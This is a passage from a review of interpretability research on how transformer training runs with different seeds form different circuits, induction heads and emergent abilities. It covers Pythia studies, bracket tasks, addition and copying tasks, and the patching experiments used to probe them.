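Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such differences matter. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, but some prompts used rare words and others used common ones. The circuits contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated the extraction with new words of similar frequency. But connections found only with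 rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task that required two different rules. In the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, the method found separate circuits that could not replace each other.

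Researchers who extract one circuit from each of two runs need to know how much two circuits extracted from the same run would differ. He et al. largely avoid this problem because they tested all single heads and, where it mattered, all pairs. Their results show that the runs differ in how strongly individual heads influence the answer, but do not show that the runs use different algorithms.

### The same job in a different layer

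*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found that transformers with two layers and one head per layer can differ in where they match brackets. The models learned to match brackets of 20 or more types, so to predict a closing bracket they had to find its opening bracket. In the usual solution, the head in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) puts about 98 per cent or more of its attention on that opening bracket. In harder versions of the task, blocking this link lowered accuracy on distant pairs of brackets by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one point.

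With one seed, the specialised attention was in layer 0 instead, and the model reached comparable accuracy. Sharma and colleagues describe the mechanism in the main text as stable across seeds. They report this exception in an appendix and do not settle its cause.

The researchers found a similar exception when they trained four models of the same design on subject–verb agreement. All four were at least 99.2 per cent accurate. In three, blocking attention from the verb to its subject in layer 1 reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information about the subject came through layer 0, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers. Someone who had studied one of the first three and then blocked only layer 1 in the fourth could have wrongly concluded that the fourth model didn't need to attend to the subject.

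### Different rules behind the same answers

In both of those tasks, the models still looked up the same information. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) describes a task in which runs could learn different rules and still give the same answers. Each document assigns values to properties and later changes them. For example, it might say three times that a lamp is red and then once that it is blue, before asking for the lamp's colour. The answer is always the latest value, but in every training document it is also the rarest value for that property. A model can therefore answer correctly by choosing either the latest value or the rarest, and the training loss doesn't favour one rule over the other.

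Liao and Liang trained transformers with 26 million parameters in 25 settings that differed in how often the old value was repeated and how far the last change was from the question. They used three seeds per setting, and all 75 runs were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

To separate the rules, the researchers edited the documents, keeping the first "red" and changing the others to "blue". Blue was still the latest value, but red was now the rarest. They recorded the share of 400 documents in which the edit made the model favour red more than before, as the rarity rule predicts. In 13 of the 25 settings, this share differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In the most extreme setting, the shares for the three seeds were 9.8, 47.7 and 97.7 per cent. Sampling error for a single run was only about 2.5 points, so a researcher with just the first run and a researcher with just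 the third would have confidently drawn opposite conclusions about the rule. The point at which runs learned the task, by contrast, depended mainly on the setting and was fairly consistent across seeds.

This difference is more fundamental than a difference in the number or location of heads, because it can affect how a model responds when the two cues conflict. But the test measures a shift in the model's preference, which may be too small to change its answer. The test also can't confirm that a model follows exactly one of the two rules, since other mechanisms could produce the same shift.

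As with the head counts, some of the variation may be due to when training stopped. Retraining with the same seed and data but a learning-rate schedule twice as long changed the share by up to 55 percentage points. In one run, the share was between 23 and 36 per cent from step 6,000 to step 10,000, jumped to 86 per cent by step 12,000 and ended at 94 per cent. Accuracy was 100 per cent at all these checkpoints, and the change was not visible in the training loss.

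## Where induction heads form, and what decides it

Transformers trained on text very reliably form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training and found induction heads in models of every size with more than one layer. The heads formed in a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, along with a visible bump in the training loss. But the 34 models differed in size and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Later studies retrained the same model several times and found that it's possible to predict when the heads will form, but not where.

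### A predictable time

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider gave models a random sequence of n tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

score = (1/n) Σ A(i, i − n + 1), summed from i = n + 1 to 2n

For the sequence "k p r k p r", the score is the average of the attention from the second "k" to the first "p", from the second "p" to the first "r", and from the second "r" to the second "k". A perfect induction head scores 1.

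They recorded when the best head's score began to rise in 35 models, with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The size of the model made no difference. Two settings of the training recipe predicted the onset well: the number of sequences in a batch, B, and the number of tokens in a sequence, C. The number of updates before the rise is about

U = 570,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula puts the onset at about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it puts the onset at about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the onset forward in updates but delay it in tokens, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about when induction heads form. The Pythia estimate is probably too early, because Trott saw previous-token heads, which induction heads need, begin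 to form only after step 512. An error of this size is unsurprising because the formula was fitted across very different training recipes.

Aoyama and colleagues retrained models with three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and sequence length to measure the effect of the seed. Induction heads began to form at nearly the same point across seeds. But these models had only two layers, so their induction heads had to be in the second, and the best head's score doesn't show which of that layer's eight heads became an induction head.

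Whether induction heads form at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often tokens recurred and how often a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When recurring tokens made up 10 per cent of the text, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 per cent of the time. When it followed 10 per cent of the time, induction heads never formed, however common the recurring tokens were. The researchers trained only one model for each combination, so the experiment can't show whether the seed matters near the boundary.

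If induction heads do help predict the data, training will replace lost ones. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an experiment that reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3 during training. The model ended up with more induction heads than it would normally have learned. Many heads can evidently take on this role, so chance could decide which ones do.

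### Six runs of a retrieval task

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for such differences in six runs of a 51-million-parameter model with eight layers of 16 heads. The training data mixed simple stories with examples that contained a secret code and, later, a question whose answer was the code. All six runs learned to retrieve the code.

This task resembles induction but doesn't require it. An induction head needs help from an earlier layer to match the current token, but the codes in this task came from a fixed list of 512 words, so a head in the first layer could find the code by recognising a word from the list.

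To find the heads responsible, Xu collected each head's output at the question in 2,000 examples and measured how many directions the outputs spanned. With p_i for the share of the outputs' total squared length that lies along direction i, the measure is

PR = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The participation ratio (PR) of a head's outputs is 1 if they all point along one line, and 20 if they spread evenly over 20 directions. A head that always attends to the same default token has a low PR. Its PR rises once it attends to a code that differs between examples. In the run with seed 42, PR rose from about 2 to more than 20 in four first-layer heads while the model was learning the task. At the end of training, these heads gave 14 to 27 per cent of their attention to the code, compared with 6 per cent or less for the other heads in that layer.

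The other five runs relied on heads in the last three layers. Xu removed the heads chosen for seeds 42 and 271 from both models:

| Heads removed | Accuracy of seed 42 (%) | Accuracy of seed 271 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 52.6 |
| Seed 42's four heads (first layer) | 15.1 | 25.1 |
| Seed 271's four heads (last two layers) | 83.8 | 27.3 |
| Random heads in the last two layers | 84.4 | 51.8 |

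Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers still left seed 42's accuracy at 82.6 per cent, so it doesn't depend on those late heads. The same architecture can therefore do this task in either early or late layers, depending on the seed.

The result for seed 271 is harder to interpret. Removing the four first-layer heads that mattered in seed 42 hurt seed 271 as much as removing the ones that mattered in seed 271 itself. Xu concludes that both runs use these four heads, but there is no reason for heads with the same numbers to have the same role in both runs. Removing any four first-layer heads might have harmed seed 271, and Xu's control can't rule this out because it removed random heads only from that model's last two layers.

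Some head numbers also recur among the five runs that use late layers, but this looks like coincidence. For example, head 13 in the last layer is on the list for three of them. Over all pairs of these runs, there are five matches, and the expected number would be 5.2 if each run had drawn its four to six heads at random from the 48 in the last three layers.

### One starting body, three sets of heads

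Head numbers can be compared across runs that start from the same weights, because each numbered head begins in the same state. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) compared such runs in *What Survives the Reset*, using a model with 127 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. They trained it on English three times from the same starting weights for its body, meaning everything except the output layer and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). Each run had new embeddings, a new data order and a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

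They counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score on random tokens was above 0.3. Evenly spread attention would give about 0.008. To compare two runs, they used the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of heads that both runs use by the number that at least one of them uses:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one run has induction heads at positions 4.2, 5.8, 7.1 and 8.6 (layer, then head), and another has them at 5.8, 7.1, 8.6 and 9.3. Of the five distinct positions, three appear in both runs, so the overlap is 0.6. The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

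Starting from the same random body, the three runs formed induction heads at 12 positions in total, an average of four per run. No two runs shared any, so the overlap was 0.00. For comparison, the probability that two random sets of four heads out of 144 have nothing in common is

(140/144) × (139/143) × (138/142) × (137/141) ≈ 0.89

If placement were random, the probability that no two of three sets overlap would be about 0.71, so zero overlap would be the usual result. Fittschen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.01 between the runs' scores for all 144 heads, but this adds little information. A few high scores dominate the correlation, so it will be near zero whenever the high-scoring heads differ.

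Fittschen and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that neither the architecture nor the initialization determines where the heads form. The runs started with different embeddings, which are part of the initialization. Three runs also can't rule out a weak influence from the shared body. An induction head in one run has a 3 per cent probability of also being one in another by chance. If the shared body raised this to 10 per cent, three runs would still have no overlap about 28 per cent of the time. At 25 per cent, they would have no overlap only about 3 per cent of the time, so a strong influence is unlikely.

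The overlap also doesn't measure whether runs form their induction heads in the same layers. Three runs could place their induction heads in layers 6 and 7 and still have zero overlap if they used different heads there. Separate figures for each layer would show whether depth is more consistent across runs than the choice of head, as it was for Trott's previous-token heads.

Previous-token heads overlapped somewhat more in these runs, at 0.14. Random sets of four among all 144 heads would average about 0.02, but if the heads had always formed in the same two layers, chance alone would give about 0.10. The overlap above 0.02 could therefore arise because these heads tend to form in the same layers across runs, even if the starting weights had no effect on individual heads.

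### Circuits that already work stay in place

Fittschen and colleagues repeated the comparison with bodies they had already trained on other data. They again replaced the embeddings, output layer and tokenizer before each of the three English runs, so anything that carried over had to come from the body.

| Starting body | Induction heads in all three runs | Positions used in any run | Induction-head overlap | Previous-token-head overlap |
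|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 12 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Trained on brackets | 0 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Trained on part-of-speech tags | 4 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Trained on English | 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

With the English body, three of the four positions were the same in every run. Two random sets of four would share at least three positions only about once in 30,000 comparisons. The body trained on part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", instead of words gave the same result, so the result doesn't require knowledge of English words.

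The body trained on brackets serves as a control because it had learned a language of 64 bracket types without forming induction heads. The induction heads that formed later were scattered almost as randomly as those of the untrained body, even though one previous-token head carried over from the bracket training and appeared at the same position in all three runs. Fixing the position of a previous-token head, the earlier half of an induction circuit, was therefore not enough to fix where the induction heads formed.

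To check that the circuit itself was responsible, Fittschen and colleagues built one by hand in a random model, at the positions it occupied in the English body. The previous-token heads show how this works. If every position has the same query and key, rotary position encoding makes the attention score depend only on the distance Δ between two tokens:

score(Δ) = Σ_p A_p cos(θ_p Δ − φ_p)

Each p is a pair of coordinates that rotates by an angle θ_p per position. Setting φ_p equal to θ_p for the fastest pairs makes their contributions peak at Δ = 1, the previous token. The slowest pairs hardly change over short distances, so the researchers used them to subtract a nearly constant amount, which makes the scores of tokens further back zero or negative. To provide the constant queries and keys, they had the first layer's MLP write the same vector at every position.

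The hand-built induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81 before any training, and they stayed at the same positions during training on English. After 30 million words, the model's perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the model with the full English-trained body and 88.4 for one that started from random weights. The hand-built circuit was enough to determine where the induction heads formed and to provide the full improvement in perplexity over random weights.

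A likely reason is that once a model has a working circuit, building another would reduce the loss much less. Xu found similar persistence in a 124-million-parameter model whose training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed Xu's test for induction before and after the switch. However, the two collections were similar, and training on the second was short.

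Heads can still change roles over longer training, as the name movers in Pythia-160M did. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar pattern for induction in Pythia-160M, where some heads' scores rose as others' fell. Fittschen and colleagues trained on at most 300 million words of English, far less text than Pythia models are trained on. An early advantage may therefore determine where induction heads first form, but not where they are later in training.

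### Three circuits compete in a small model

With a random body, no circuit starts with such an advantage. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied what decides the outcome in this case, using a model small enough to map, with three layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each input is four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and the model has to supply that token's partner. The pairings change from one input to the next, so memorising them doesn't help.

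An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, which leaves three possibilities:

| Circuit | Attends to the previous token | Matches and retrieves | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Head in layer 1 | Head in layer 2 | α, β, γ |
| 1–3 | Head in layer 1 | Head in layer 3 | α, β′, γ′ |
| 2–3 | Head in layer 2 | Head in layer 3 | α′, β″, γ′ |

The coordinates measure how strongly the weights perform particular operations. α and α′ measure how strongly layers 1 and 2 attend to the previous token. The three versions of β measure how strongly the later head compares the current token with what the earlier head has fetched. γ and γ′ measure how strongly the model outputs the token that layer 2 or layer 3 has retrieved.

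A few numbers can replace the full weights because the task has symmetries. Renaming the tokens or shifting the pairs along the sequence leaves the task unchanged, so the average gradient must have the same symmetries. Musat and colleagues prove that a model whose weights consist only of such simple actions keeps this form throughout training. In an earlier paper, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Musat and other colleagues found that three coordinates were enough to describe how an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer model.

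The proof assumes fixed output-value matrices, token and position vectors at right angles to one another, and gradients averaged over all possible data. It doesn't show that weights starting outside this simple form will move towards it, although they did in the two-layer experiments. The three-layer experiment enforced the form by resetting all other directions to zero after every step.

They then trained several thousand models, each with starting values for β and β″ drawn at random between 0 and 0.6 and the other coordinates set to zero. After training, they tested each circuit with the rest removed and called the one with the lowest loss the winner. Plotting the winners by the two starting values gives a map with a region for each circuit.

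Whether a circuit wins seems to depend on the starting values of other circuits' coordinates as well as its own. Circuit 2–3 tends to win when its own coordinate, β″, starts large. But a large initial β also helps circuit 1–3, which doesn't use β, and circuit 1–2 seems to need both a large β and a large β″, even though β″ is the coordinate of circuit 2–3.

Musat and colleagues explain this through cooperation and competition between circuits. Circuits 1–2 and 1–3 both depend on layer 1 attending to the previous token. If β starts high, this attention becomes useful sooner, so α probably grows faster, and circuit 1–3 can use the same attention. The two circuits can also operate together, with one previous-token head feeding two induction heads. On the map, the boundary between them is gradual.

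The boundaries with circuit 2–3 are sharp, so a small change in the starting values can change which circuit forms. Circuit 2–3 needs the head in layer 2 to attend to the previous token, while circuit 1–2 needs that head to match tokens, and one head can't fully do both at once. This may also explain why a large β″ helps circuit 1–2 form. By strengthening circuit 2–3, a large β″ would suppress circuit 1–3, and circuit 1–2 could then form instead. Musat and colleagues say that the training curves of 12 runs appear to support this account. Holding α′ at zero would test it more directly, because circuit 2–3 could then never form, and a large β″ should no longer help circuit 1–2.

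The competition between circuits 1–3 and 2–3 needs a further explanation. Musat and colleagues say that the two circuits use the same layers in different ways, but both use layer 3 to match tokens, and a single induction head can draw on two previous-token heads. In Fittschen and colleagues' English body, one induction head received 53 per cent of its key signal through one previous-token head and 35 per cent through another. Perhaps the circuit that develops first lowers the loss, leaving little for the other to improve.

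Musat and colleagues prove an effect of this kind for memorisation in a two-layer model. Once the model has memorised the usual partners of common tokens, the gradient that builds the induction circuit shrinks to roughly the share of examples that memory can't solve:

remaining share = r + (1 − r)v

Here r is the share of queries with rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and v is the share of common tokens that appear with an unusual partner. If r is 10 per cent and v is 20 per cent, only 28 per cent of the gradient remains, so the induction head forms later.

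Deeper models can also form their main circuit in different layers. Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer models on a task with two lookups in a row. The main circuit was in layers 1, 3 and 4 in one model and layers 1, 2 and 3 in the other. They give only one random seed for this experiment, so it is unclear why the two models differed.

### Separating the possible causes

In the small model, the starting weights determine which circuit the model ends up with. In Fittschen and colleagues' larger model, the induction heads formed in different places even though most of the starting weights stayed the same. These results are compatible because the larger model's embeddings, tokenizer and data order also changed, and any of these could have made a different circuit develop faster early in training.

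The larger model also has far more possible circuits. Its 12 layers of 12 heads contain 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, compared with three in the small model. With so many near-equal candidates, a slight change early in training could change which pair forms the circuit.

Musat and colleagues chose the starting weights in a way that probably makes the weights' influence look stronger than it usually is. They gave two coordinates values of up to 0.6 and set the rest to zero. An ordinary random start spreads the weights over all directions, so every coordinate begins close to zero. Most ordinary runs would therefore start in one small corner of the map, where random differences in the training data may matter more.

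The six Pythia-160M runs that vary the starting weights and the data separately could directly test which of the two decides where induction heads form. Researchers could compute the Jaccard overlap between the induction heads of the original run and those of each of the three runs that differ from it only in their data. High overlap would suggest that the starting weights decide, and overlap near zero would suggest that the data does. It would be best to measure this soon after the heads form, before later drift can blur the result. For the three runs with new starting weights, it would make sense to compare only the layers in which the heads form.

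*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared these runs to find out which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training. The broad pattern was stable in both groups, though it varied somewhat more when the data order changed than when the starting weights did. The comparison doesn't show where induction heads form.

The Pythia runs can't separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the body, because a new weight seed changes both. Fittschen and colleagues' setup could do this by changing only the embeddings in one group of runs and only the data order in another. A run on 100 million words takes about 40 minutes on one GPU, so ten runs per group would be practical and would detect much weaker influences than three runs can. Another group should repeat the same run exactly. Fittschen and colleagues noticed that their reruns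 gave slightly different results because the computations aren't perfectly repeatable. If induction heads also form in different places across such reruns, fixing every random seed would not determine where they form.

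## Abilities that some runs learn and others do not

With suitable data, every run forms induction heads, but some other abilities appear in only some runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained up to 250 copies of the same small model. On some tests, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. The split was clearest near the model size where the ability first appears.

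The fact that some runs learn abilities that others do not is relevant to a long dispute about emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to gain suddenly. Most plots of these sudden gains show a single run at each model size.

### How a growing share of successes can look like a jump

Suppose researchers train ten runs at each of four sizes. A run scores 90 per cent if it has learned the skill and 5 per cent if it hasn't:

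| Size | Runs that learn the skill | Average score (%) | Most common score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 of 10 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Medium | 3 of 10 | 30.5 | 5 |
| Large | 6 of 10 | 56 | 90 |
| Very large | 9 of 10 | 81.5 | 90 |

Failed runs score 5 per cent and successful runs score 90 per cent at both the medium and large sizes, so the average score is 5 + 85p, where p is the share of runs that succeed. The average rises by 25.5 points between the two sizes because more runs succeed. The most common score rises from 5 to 90 per cent because most runs succeed at the large size.

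A researcher who trains one run per size has a 34 per cent chance of getting scores of 5, 5, 90 and 90, which looks as if the skill appears at the large size. In other draws, the jump comes at a different size, or the score rises and then falls.

In one experiment on a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with seed 93 improved abruptly at one size, while those trained with seed 205 improved almost linearly with size. Sharing a seed doesn't make runs of different sizes related, because the starting weights it produces for a small model have no meaningful connection to those for a larger one. In a summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* for general readers, they warn against judging what models of a given size can do from a single one.

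### Addition with 200 seeds per size

For their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the answer backwards and had markers to help line up the digits. The researchers trained 200 runs at each size, varying the width from 1 to 12 heads per layer in six-layer models and the depth from 1 to 12 layers in models with eight heads per layer.

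At the smallest sizes, no run could add the longer numbers. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers in one series and at two heads per layer in the other, and from then on the scores formed two clusters. As the models grew, the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually. The most common score jumped only at a larger size.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the smallest size at which any run succeeded as the minimum capacity for the task. But even 200 seeds can miss a rare success. If one run in 500 succeeded at some size, 200 runs would include no success about two-thirds of the time.

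A larger model can also have a lower chance of success. On the counting task, with depth fixed at four layers, average accuracy fell over part of the range as the models got wider, then recovered. Among runs with at least 50 per cent accuracy, the average rose throughout, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding.

### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

These tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a modest difference in skill could look like the difference between failure and success. If a model gets each of 40 digits right independently with a probability of 0.9, it gets only 1.5 per cent of whole answers right. At 0.99, it gets 67 per cent right.

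Zhao and colleagues checked this with a continuous measure. For each sum, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all sums. The runs still formed two clusters at the sizes where accuracy had shown them, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the only cause. But a measure based only on the worst token can also exaggerate differences, because one badly predicted token determines the score for the whole sum.

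### Resetting the top of a larger model

To test larger language models without fully retraining them, Zhao and colleagues started from two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model on a mixture of web news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The main text gives 80 resets per mixture, but an appendix gives 20 for the comparison of mixtures in the larger model.

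Most of the 0.5-billion-parameter runs scored close to zero when MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the training data. When the share was 10 per cent, one cluster of runs scored close to zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing. When the share was over 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or higher. Every run of the larger model reached that level with a share of only 10 per cent.

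A score near zero is worse than guessing, so those runs were failing to answer in the required format. The two clusters therefore mainly separate runs that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question from runs that hadn't, and are much weaker evidence of differences in knowledge.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy. For the 10 per cent mixture, they obtained a p-value below 0.001 on Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores is from the closest distribution with one peak. Across runs of the same kind, the distribution of training loss had a single, smooth peak, so nobody could have used it to separate the successful runs from the failed ones.

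These runs only approximate retraining from scratch because they all share the pretrained weights below the final attention layer. The lower layers therefore started with the same circuits in every run, and existing circuits can stay in place during further training, as Fittschen and colleagues found for induction heads. The original models could also answer MMLU questions before the reset, and relearning a format with a damaged top layer may depend on chance differently from learning it for the first time.

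### When the second cluster is another rule

A score of zero can also mean that a run has learned a different rule. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit every question in the training data.

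On test sentences where the rules give different answers, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent accuracy. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently used the simpler rule. Each larger model applied its rule more consistently, so the differences between runs were greater. Liao and Liang's models show a similar ambiguity, as they could answer with either the latest or the rarest value.

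Attention patterns can show which rule a run has learned without causing the model to follow that rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of brackets. A model could check that the brackets were properly nested, or only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary data, but their results fell into clusters on sequences where the two rules give different answers.

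Models with heads that tracked nesting on ordinary data usually applied the nesting rule to the new sequences. But when Li and colleagues removed such heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would use it. A head that appears only in successful runs therefore may not produce the ability. The 270 models also differed in depth, width and weight decay, so the seed accounts for only part of the variation.

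### When Pythia runs learn to copy

Baherwani and colleagues looked for similar variation in ordinary pretraining, using the ten Pythia runs at each of five model sizes. In their copying task, the prompt contains a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last token. A run solves the task if it assigns the missing token the highest probability. The researchers tested the saved checkpoints to find the point of emergence, when a run first solves the task.

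Some runs of the smaller models never solved the task, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The training step at which runs learned the task varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Some runs at those two sizes could still fail, because even with a failure rate of one in four, ten runs would all succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

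The change within a run can be sharp. Baherwani's blog post about the study, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), describes a 410-million-parameter run whose probability for the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. Baherwani argues that the jump can't be an artefact of a threshold, because probability is continuous.

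Models compute probabilities from scores with the softmax function, which can make steady progress look sudden. With only one rival token, the correct token has a probability of 1.8 per cent when its score is 4 points behind, 12 per cent when it is 2 points behind, and 50 per cent when the scores are equal. A plot of the score difference would show whether the ability had been building up before the probability jumped.

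Baherwani and colleagues saw abrupt changes on other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and indirect object identification. They note that most runs at about the size of GPT-2 small often cannot do the latter, whereas He and colleagues found that all ten Pythia-160M runs were at least 90 per cent accurate. The two tests differ, since Baherwani and colleagues used a single example and required the right name to be the most probable of all tokens.

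### Moving attention patterns back one checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues' patching test compares the checkpoints just before and just after the point of emergence. With A for a head's attention pattern and V for the values it can copy, the test has four steps:

1. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record each head's pattern, A′.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but make one head output A′V instead of AV. Its values and all the other weights stay as they were.
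3. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct token, and rank the heads by the increase.
4. Impose the patterns of the highest-ranked heads together, up to 16 of them.

Sixteen heads closed most of the gap between the checkpoints, and in the 410-million-parameter run with the sharp jump, the previous-token head and the copying head alone closed most of it. For indirect objects, one influential head divided its attention between the names before emergence, with substantial weight on "John", and put most of its weight on "Mary" afterwards.

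Both checkpoints come from the same run, so the head numbers match and the researchers didn't have to align the heads. The test shows that the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the remaining computation once it had the right attention patterns.

The patching result does not show that the patched heads' own weights had changed, because a head's attention pattern also depends on the residual stream it reads. If a previous-token head began to work, an induction head in a later layer would attend to new positions even if its own weights stayed the same. Imposing that new pattern alone could then restore copying.

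Many of the most influential heads, especially at early checkpoints, had simply moved more attention to the first token at every position. A head that does this may help by no longer adding irrelevant information. Baherwani and colleagues also excluded these heads to focus on patterns they could interpret, so their list doesn't cover everything that changed.

The test is also impossible in runs that never learn to copy, because they have no later, successful checkpoint to take attention patterns from. Researchers could instead match the heads of a failed run with those of a successful one and impose the successful run's patterns. If copying then worked, the failed run would have been missing little besides those patterns.

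### Learning a matrix one row at a time

In language, nobody knows in advance which attention patterns a model should learn. Baherwani and colleagues therefore built a task with a known answer. The model sees a random state of S bits and predicts the next state, in which each bit is the sum of certain earlier bits, with even sums written as 0 and odd sums as 1. A fixed matrix specifies which bits to add. Here is an example with four bits:

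| Row of the matrix | Bits to add | Output for the state 1 0 1 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 0 | First and third | 0 |
| 0 1 0 1 | Second and fourth | 1 |
| 1 1 0 0 | First and second | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 | Third and fourth | 0 |

This is a linear map, and each row of its matrix also gives the ideal attention pattern for one output. A partly correct pattern helps little. Knowing only the first bit doesn't help predict the first output, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the sum.

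A one-layer transformer learned such a matrix in separate jumps, with the loss on one output falling to zero while the loss on others stayed high. During one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads narrowed their attention and together picked out the bits for one row. Runs with different seeds learned the rows in different orders. Every row had the same number of ones, so none was obviously easier, and small differences between runs could determine which row was learned first.

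The average loss hides much of the difference between runs. An output that the model can only guess has a loss of about 0.69, so with 16 outputs, learning to predict one of them lowers the average by only 0.04. Two runs can therefore have the same average loss at some step but have learned to predict different outputs.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether attention was the bottleneck by raising the attention scores of the correct positions during training. They adapted this test from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025), which found that directly changing attention alters how long a model stays stuck. On a task with 16 bits, of which each output used eight, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the raised scores learned the task in under 1,000.

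Gopalani and Hu also found that attention improves during the plateau, before the loss falls. A run whose loss is still flat may therefore be close to learning the task, and its later success is less random than the loss curve suggests.

### More heads and more chances

Baherwani and colleagues' idea that each head is an independent chance to find the right pattern fits the greater reliability of the larger Pythia models. If each head had, for example, a 2 per cent chance of finding the pattern, at least one would succeed in 38 per cent of models with 24 heads, as in Pythia-14M, and in 95 per cent of models with 144 heads, as in Pythia-160M.

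The total number of heads can't be the only factor. On the linear map, adding layers, which also adds heads, often made learning worse, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task in 10,000 steps. Pythia's 31- and 70-million-parameter models allow another check because both have 48 heads. If the number of heads determines how often copying emerges, it should emerge about equally often in both sizes, though ten runs of each would reveal only a large difference.

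Earlier training on artificial data may also make a run more likely to learn an ability. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models with four seeds, starting either from random weights or from a first stage of training on brackets or cellular automata, which are patterns that evolve by simple local rules. Models given either first stage tended to learn to continue a repeated word earlier. In one seed, only the model first trained on cellular automata had learned indirect object identification by step 5,000. No model had learned the copying task by then, and four seeds are too few to estimate how much the first stage changes the odds.

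### Why simple heads keep to a schedule

Runs learn to copy a string at scattered points in training, while Trott found that each run's best previous-token head emerges at a similar point in training across runs. These findings are compatible because copying a string needs sparse patterns in several heads that work together.

Some abilities appear at regular times. Baherwani and colleagues found that even small models learned early to complete a repeated word, as expected if they had formed induction heads. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, nine runs of Pythia-14M followed similar schedules in learning to separate the meanings of ambiguous words.

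Part of the irregularity may come from testing a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the same run learned to complete them at different training steps. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one point and when to copy at different points for different prompts. Averaging over many prompts would blur these differences and might make the runs look more alike.

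They then checked whether different prompts depended on the same heads by comparing the 16 most influential heads for each prompt in every 410-million-parameter run that solved all the prompts. The Jaccard overlap averaged 0.23, against about 0.05 for random sets. In the original run, ten of the 16 heads were the same, but in seed 9 only two were, which could easily happen by chance. The comparison covers seven runs and excludes seeds 2, 3 and 8, which didn't solve every prompt. Success on the first prompt therefore overstates how reliably models of this size copy.

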